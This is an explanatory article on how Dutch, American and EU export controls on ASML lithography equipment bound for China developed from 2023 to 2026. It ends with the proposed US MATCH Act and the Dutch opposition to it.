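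The new K value of 0.25 separates immersion machines from dry ones. At that value, a machine using 193-nanometre light falls below the limit once its aperture reaches about 1.07, which is possible only with a liquid. With K at 0.35, it would need an aperture of about 1.50. No machine reached that. ASML's product page *TWINSCAN NXT:2000i* describes that immersion model's aperture of 1.35 as "the highest in the industry".

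The value of K was enough to explain why immersion machines were not controlled, though the old formula also did not account for multiple patterning. The formula gave a resolution of 50 nanometres for the NXT:2000i, but ASML lists its finest resolution as 38 nanometres, so the formula understated what the machine could do.

The second condition, on overlay, separates some immersion machines from others. Overlay is how far a new pattern is out of line with the one already on the wafer. It matters particularly in multiple patterning, because the separate exposures have to fit together. Raaijmakers reports in *ASML reduces DUV overlay error to 1 nanometer* that the overlay of ASML's best immersion machines improved from 3 nanometres in 2010 to 1.4 in the NXT:2000i and 1 in the NXT:2050i.

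The order uses "dedicated chuck overlay", for which the same machine prints both patterns (a chuck is the table that holds the wafer). Raaijmakers describes ASML's version of the test, in which the machine prints a grid of 49 marks in one layer and repeats it in the next. A sensor then measures how far apart the matching marks are.

The NXT:2000i has an overlay of 1.4 nanometres, so it meets the overlay condition and needs a licence. The older NXT:1980Di has the same aperture, so it also passes the first test. But ASML's *TWINSCAN NXT:1980Di* gives its overlay as 1.6 nanometres or less, which is 0.1 nanometres too high for the order to apply.

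| Machine | Aperture | Smallest feature, K = 0.35 | Smallest feature, K = 0.25 | Overlay | Dutch licence from September 2023? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, 193 nm light | 0.93 | 72.6 nm | 51.9 nm | Irrelevant | No |
| NXT:1980Di | 1.35 | 50.0 nm | 35.7 nm | 1.6 nm or less | No |
| NXT:2000i | 1.35 | 50.0 nm | 35.7 nm | 1.4 nm | Yes |

When ASML shipped the first NXT:1980Di, it also reported that the machine had achieved a lower overlay of 1.2 nanometres, which would be low enough to require a licence (ASML, 2015). The order refers to a machine's "maximum" overlay, which suggests that the guaranteed figure counts, not the best result. But the order gives no method for measuring overlay, so in practice whether a machine needs a licence depends heavily on the manufacturer's specification.

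The two models differed only slightly, although the rule was meant to isolate the most advanced equipment. ASML advertises the NXT:1980Di, too, for multiple patterning and "advanced nodes". According to a Reuters report that Bits&Chips summarised, Washington was dissatisfied with the Dutch threshold and was already preparing its own restrictions on older models. The Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the NXT:1970i and 1980i in September 2024 (ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024)).

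### The other listed equipment

The annex also lists equipment for other steps in chipmaking:

- pellicles for EUV machines, which are thin membranes that keep dust off the mask, and the equipment that makes them;
- certain machines for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film one layer of atoms at a time, when they deposit metals that set the voltage at which a transistor switches on;
- certain machines for epitaxy, which grows crystalline layers of silicon or silicon-germanium on the wafer;
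- machines that fill gaps narrower than 25 nanometres between metal wires with a "low-k" insulator, a material that reduces electrical interference between them.

Bits&Chips named ASM International, the Dutch maker of deposition equipment, as the other company affected besides ASML. The ministry said only that a "very limited number" of companies made the listed equipment and that it accounted for a small part of their sales.

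Schreinemacher had told Eppink that the measure concerned only Dutch technologies. The order therefore did little to put into law the other promise that CSIS's sources had reported, that Dutch companies would not replace American suppliers in China. A company that developed a substitute for an American tool would need an export licence only if the substitute matched an entry in the annex.

Japan's rules took effect earlier, on 23 July 2023, and covered a wider range of equipment. The Japanese trade ministry added 23 types of chipmaking tools to its control list, including tools for lithography, deposition, etching, cleaning and inspection. Japanese companies make equipment for more of these steps than Dutch companies do. Like the Dutch government, the ministry did not name China as the target, but it made licences easier to obtain for exports to a group of friendly countries and territories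 that included the United States, South Korea and Taiwan and excluded China.

### ASML's forecast

In March, ASML did not yet know exactly which immersion machines the government meant by "most advanced". It assumed the term covered the NXT:2000i and later models (ASML's *Statement regarding additional export controls* (2023)), and the order later confirmed this. ASML expected no material effect on its 2023 results or longer-term plans, and repeated that forecast on 30 June in its *Statement regarding Dutch government's export control regulations announcement* (2023).

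ASML gave two main reasons for its forecast. Customers making mainly older types of chips were "well served" by its less advanced immersion machines, which it could still sell without a Dutch licence. Its long-term plans also depended more on worldwide demand than on where customers were. In March it had added that the forecast reflected its expectations of Dutch licensing policy, without saying what they were. The forecast concerned ASML's finances, so it is weak evidence of how much the controls would hold back Chinese chipmakers.

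### China's response

On 20 March, Het Financieele Dagblad reported that China had warned the Dutch cabinet over the planned controls. MPs asked for a response, and Schreinemacher sent one to the Tweede Kamer on 21 April. She wrote that the Chinese ambassador, Tan, was responsible for his own statements, and that the cabinet valued respectful communication between countries and had raised its concerns about this. She also stressed how much the two countries mattered to each other, putting their trade at €73 billion in 2021. She wrote that the Netherlands was discussing the measures with China and would continue to explain them.

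When the order came out, Schreinemacher again avoided singling out China. "We've taken this step on national security grounds," she said in the Government of the Netherlands' *Government publishes additional export measures for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2023), which repeated that the policy was country-neutral.

Three days later, on 3 July, China announced that exporters of gallium and germanium would need a licence from 1 August. Chipmakers and other electronics manufacturers use both metals. The commerce ministry and the customs administration issued the measure jointly, according to Mayer Brown's *China Imposes New Export Controls on Two Minerals Critical to the Manufacture* (2023). Like the Dutch order, it required a licence rather than banning exports, and the commerce ministry likewise cited national security.

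Many observers saw China's export controls on critical metals as retaliation. The South China Morning Post's *China curbs critical metal exports in retaliation for Western restrictions on chip* (2023) pointed to the timing. Lawyers were more cautious. Winston & Strawn's *China Places Export Controls on Raw Materials Used in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (2023) said the measure "appears calculated to respond" to controls by the United States and its allies since 2022, while Mayer Brown called it "potentially related" to the Dutch order.

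The link is therefore an inference. China's stated reason did not mention the Netherlands, and the timing fits a response to the American and Japanese controls as well as the Dutch ones. China may plausibly have been retaliating against all three countries together. But three days is very little time to prepare a new licensing system, so the Dutch order more likely influenced the date of the announcement than the decision to impose controls.

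## How the controls were tightened and disputed from late 2023 to 2026

### The American rule of October 2023

The Dutch order still allowed ASML to sell China the NXT:1980Di, which fell just outside its overlay limit. The US government had no obvious way to stop those sales, since even an EUV machine had apparently contained too little American content to reach the 25% threshold in the de minimis rule.

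In October 2023 the Commerce Department lowered that threshold to zero for immersion machines with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, so a single American part was enough to bring such a machine under American control. The range began where the Dutch one ended and covered two older ASML models, the NXT:1970i and 1980i.

The zero threshold applied only if the machine was going to a factory that made advanced chips. A Chinese factory making older chips could still buy an NXT:1980i without an American licence. The rule also exempted any machine that the exporting country had put on its own control list. The Dutch government could therefore take over the licensing decisions, but only by adding the two models to its own list.

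### Halted shipments and the servicing dispute

ASML kept shipping its newest immersion machines to China after the Dutch order took effect, because the government had licensed some shipments for the rest of 2023. Unnamed sources told Bloomberg that Sullivan called the Dutch government about these exports late in 2023, and that American officials asked ASML to cancel some planned deliveries. In early January 2024, ASML announced that the Dutch government had partly revoked its licence for two models.

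The order of events suggests that the American request had an effect, though neither government has published a record of the call. The minister can withdraw a licence on policy grounds alone, so these events are not evidence that ASML had broken the rules.

Washington then turned to the machines already in Chinese factories. In April 2024 it was about to send a delegation to the Netherlands that included Estevez of the Commerce Department. Lim (2024) wrote in *The U.S. reportedly wants the Netherlands to stop fixing advanced chipmaking tools* that the United States reportedly wanted the Dutch government to order companies to stop servicing sensitive equipment that Chinese firms had bought before the controls. The United States was also pressing Japan and South Korea to tighten their rules.

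Lithography machines need constant maintenance, so a servicing ban, unlike a sales ban, could reduce the number of advanced chips China made with equipment it already owned. It would also hurt Chinese customers more, and President Xi Jinping had just warned Rutte, who visited in late March, that cutting off supply chains would lead only to "division and confrontation".

The Dutch government already had some control over servicing, since its order covered parts, software and technical knowledge for the listed machines. But the US government evidently did not get the full ban on servicing it wanted, because members of Congress were still trying to impose one in 2026.

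### The Dutch changes of 2024 and 2025

On 6 September 2024 the Dutch government extended its licence requirement to the two older models, effective the next day. The amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2024), kept the original wavelength and resolution tests. It added a second class of machine, with an overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nanometres, the same range as the American rule. The ministry expected nine licence applications at first and five a year after that.

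Reinette Klever, who had succeeded Schreinemacher as trade minister, presented this as a Dutch decision. "I've made this decision for reasons of security," she said in the Dutch government's *The Netherlands expands export control measure for advanced semiconductor manufacturing equipment* (2024), citing technological advances and "the current geopolitical context". ASML (2024) called it a "technical change". In line with the American exemption, the company would now apply for these licences to the Dutch government instead of the American one. ASML expected no effect on its finances.

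The matching numbers make ASML's account of what changed in practice more convincing. Klever's security argument would have applied equally well a year earlier, when the Dutch government chose to leave these machines out. But the Dutch rule covered every destination outside the EU, while the American rule had covered only certain factories, and Dutch rather than American officials would now decide each case. China's commerce ministry said it was "dissatisfied" and accused the United States of coercing other countries, according to Reuters.

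Klever's next amendment, Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Minister voor Buitenlandse Handel en Ontwikkelingshulp* (2025), appeared on 15 January 2025 and took effect on 1 April. It dealt mostly with equipment that a factory uses alongside a lithography machine or to get more out of one:

- inspection systems that can find defects of 21 nanometres or less on a patterned wafer;
- systems that measure overlay to within 0.5 nanometres;
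- more kinds of deposition equipment, including tools for molybdenum and ruthenium, and certain cleaning tools;
- upgrades that raise the output of a controlled immersion machine by 1% or more;
- software that optimises the mask patterns for DUV lithography.

The entry on upgrades mattered most for machines already in China. A factory that could not buy another immersion machine could still try to process more wafers an hour with the ones it had, but ASML now needed a licence to export equipment for that purpose.

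A week after the amendment appeared, and two days after Donald Trump returned to the White House, Dutch Prime Minister Dick Schoof said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Trump. He also said the two countries "are aligned" on China policy (Bloomberg, *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says*, 2025).

The third amendment followed from the EU's new control list of November 2025. That list covered the newest immersion machines, so Staatscourant's *Regeling van de Staatssecretaris van Buitenlandse Zaken* (2025) removed them from the Dutch list. The older class stayed on the Dutch list, together with the upgrades and most of the equipment added in January. Customs converted existing licences, and the ministry expected no extra administrative costs for companies.

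| Period | Overlay of 1.50 nm or less | Overlay above 1.50 and up to 2.40 nm |
|---|---|---|
| From September 2023 | Dutch licence | No Dutch licence |
| After the American rule of October 2023 | Dutch licence | American licence for factories making advanced chips |
| From 7 September 2024 | Dutch licence | Dutch licence |
| From 15 November 2025 | Dutch licence, under the EU list | Dutch licence, under the national list |

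A Dutch minister could in principle drop the older machines from the national list by issuing another order. But under the 2023 American rule, doing so would end the exemption, and Washington would again control licensing for advanced Chinese factories.

### What the controls did to sales and to Chinese chipmaking

ASML sold more to China after the controls began. China was its third-largest market in 2021 and 2022 and its second-largest in 2023, according to Lim. NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026) cites the broadcaster NOS's figure of €27 billion in Chinese revenue over three years. That was between 26% and 36% of ASML's total revenue. In 2022 the share could not have been much above a fifth.

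Buying ahead of the controls probably explains part of the rise. Chinese chipmakers had several months' warning of the Dutch order, could receive some licensed machines until the end of 2023, and had good reason to expect more restrictions. CSIS had described the same behaviour before the October 2022 rules. But China also had a large industry making older kinds of chip, with 31% of such production in 2023, second to Taiwan's 44%, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce cited by Lim. These factories needed machines that ASML could still sell freely, and a revenue total does not separate their orders from stockpiling.

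China's share of ASML's revenue later fell. It was nearly a third in 2025, according to a Politico report summarised in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (Stanciuc, 2026). ASML expected it to be about 20% in 2026, according to *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales* (Quell, 2026).

China's share of ASML's sales could have fallen a long way without much change in the amount it spent, because demand for AI chips was pushing up sales everywhere else. ASML sold €11.7 billion of machines and services in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate for the whole year, a fifth of sales would be about €9.4 billion, slightly more than China's average annual spending over the previous three years. The real figure may be lower.

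Sales figures are also weak evidence of which chips China can make. The best-known evidence is the processor in Huawei's Mate 60 phone, released at the end of August 2023. It was more advanced than the older chips usually associated with DUV machines, and some analysts speculated that a Chinese factory had made it with an ASML DUV machine.

If they were right, the chip showed what multiple patterning could do without EUV. The Dutch order took effect only days after the phone went on sale, so any machine involved must have arrived earlier, and the chip did not mean the order had failed. The case helps explain why American officials later demanded an end to servicing.

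People disagree about whether the controls have slowed China's progress or sped it up. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence had expected such controls to slow China down, while Wennink had warned that China would eventually build the machines itself. ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, similarly said in October 2026 that limits on sales would only make Chinese rivals develop their own tools faster. Lim reported in 2024 that Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment and Naura were working on substitutes.

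Both views could be right. A factory may lose several years of production because it cannot buy a Dutch machine, while a Chinese toolmaker gains a guaranteed customer for the same reason. The disagreement is about which effect is larger and how long the harm to factories lasts. Nobody can observe how quickly Chinese toolmakers would have advanced without the controls, so neither ASML's revenue nor a single phone chip can settle the question. Figures on the yield and cost of China's advanced chips, and on how well Chinese immersion machines perform in mass production, would be better evidence.

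### Pax Silica and the accusation of June 2026

In June 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China, according to people familiar with the talks cited by Bloomberg (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*). ASML replied that it had "never shipped an EUV machine to China", nor any component or equipment specially designed for one.

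That statement covers only what ASML itself shipped, so it does not rule out that another owner moved a machine. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, is roughly the size of a school bus and needs constant servicing, so ASML also argued that nobody could move one, let alone run it, without the company knowing. Unnamed senior officials claimed to have indications that ASML was not acting in good faith, but declined to provide evidence. The Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had any proof.

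Days later, on 23 June, the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed a declaration in Washington joining Pax Silica, an American-led alliance that coordinates supply chains for chips and AI to reduce reliance on China. The United States had launched it in December 2025, and its members include Japan, South Korea, Britain and Australia. The Netherlands attended the launch but waited to sign until the European Commission did, also on 23 June.

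Sjoerdsma had come mainly to argue against a bill in Congress that would let the United States restrict ASML's sales directly. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*, links this effort to the Dutch decision to join the pact. The cabinet hoped that presenting itself as a reliable partner would persuade Congress that the existing restrictions were enough. Sjoerdsma met Lutnick as well as lawmakers, according to Sterling and Alper in *Dutch official presses US lawmakers over China chip export bill*.

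### The MATCH Act

The bill was the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act. Members of both parties introduced it in the House on 2 April 2026, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it on 22 April, according to AIP's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026* (2026). Two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced a companion bill on 13 April.

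The text of the US Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) sets out a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

1. The Commerce and State Departments begin talks at once with each allied country that makes the listed equipment, and have 60 days to draw up lists of equipment and factories.
2. Within 150 days they must certify to Congress either that the country has adopted matching controls or that diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm national security.
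3. If they certify failure, the Commerce Department must apply American controls to that country's equipment.

The departments can extend the 150-day deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the ally is taking "concrete, verifiable steps" towards its own controls. If the bill became law at the end of December 2026, the Netherlands would have until about the end of May 2027, or late August with an extension. *Goodlander Helps Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Goodlander's office, describes the deadline as one for allies to "demonstrate progress". The Senate text is stricter, since progress only makes an ally eligible for the extension.

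The controls would go well beyond the Dutch ones. They would cover all immersion machines, whatever their overlay, and licensing officials would have to apply a policy of refusal to all of China. The only exception would be for existing factories that foreign companies own and operate.

The bill sets stricter rules for plants owned by Chinese makers of advanced chips, Chinese toolmakers and several named companies, including SMIC and Huawei. These plants could not receive any equipment that the United States can bring under its jurisdiction. The ban would cut off SMIC's older plants, which the October 2022 rules had largely spared, and would probably block even the sale of a dry DUV machine to a 28-nanometre plant.

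The bill would also stop servicing at these plants. It defines servicing to include repairs, remote help, software updates, training and troubleshooting.

The United States would claim jurisdiction over foreign products with any American content and over products containing chips presumably made with American technology, a category that could include almost any modern machine. This would remove the obstacle that prevented Washington from blocking the EUV sale in 2019.

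CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* says the bill aims to close the gaps that let China acquire advanced tools from suppliers outside the United States. Senator Pete Ricketts, the bill's Republican sponsor, argued in a release published by the Senate Democrats that existing controls were a "patchwork" that targeted particular companies and that Beijing evaded through front companies. He added that American toolmakers faced tighter limits than competitors in allied countries, which "puts American companies last".

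The first argument is the stronger one for covering the whole country, because a seller may not know where an immersion machine will end up or what a factory will later make with it. The second argument, about competition, is weaker for lithography because American companies do not make machines like ASML's.

The Senate sponsors also wrote that a diplomatic agreement is "the best and most sustainable path to alignment". For the Dutch, the deadline undermines that promise. The MATCH Act would write into law a threat to extend American rules without Dutch consent, which no official had made publicly in January 2023.

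### The Dutch response

Sjoerdsma first set out the government's objections in written answers to MPs in the spring, focusing on the bill's reach beyond American borders, the South China Morning Post reported. In Washington in June, he said export controls work best "when countries cooperate out of conviction". As an MP in December 2022, he had himself asked the cabinet about its reported deal with the Americans.

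On 26 November he told parliament that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to". He said the restrictions went "far, far too far" and could leave ASML unable to do any business in China. *The Netherlands to do everything in its power to block MATCH Act* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, adds that he objected to including technologies that cannot be used to make AI chips.

That objection fits the text, which would bar equipment from some Chinese factories regardless of the chips they make. Supporters could reply that immersion machines are useful for both older and advanced chips, so a rule based on what a factory currently makes would be easy to get around. This argument is weaker for dry machines.

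Estimates of the cost to ASML vary. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝* (葉, 2026), a Taiwanese summary of foreign reports, cites a JPMorgan estimate that ASML's 2028 revenue would be 10% lower than expected. ASML expected about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China, so JPMorgan's estimate implies a smaller loss than would result from the complete exclusion Sjoerdsma warned of.

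A servicing ban could also cause harm beyond ASML. Many ordinary products depend on chips from Chinese factories, and those factories would gradually lose production if nobody could repair their machines. Gore-Langton compares a ban with China's 2025 decision to block exports of chips made by Nexperia, a manufacturer based in the Netherlands. That decision left carmakers around the world short of parts within weeks.

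As of 5 December 2026, the MATCH Act was not law. Its supporters were trying to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress hoped to pass before its holiday recess, and the final wording could still change. An amendment filed with the House Rules Committee (2026) in June, for example, allowed 90 days rather than 60 for the first review of equipment and factories. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, had joined the Dutch in insisting that allies negotiate export controls. 葉 reported that, according to a senior European official, the White House had answered EU complaints by calling the bill an initiative of Congress alone.

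Sjoerdsma told MPs that the cabinet was preparing for the bill to pass and would then "seek to prevent it from taking effect". Under the Senate text, American controls on Dutch equipment would follow only after the Commerce and State Departments certified that diplomacy had failed, so the Dutch could still try to persuade the administration not to certify this.
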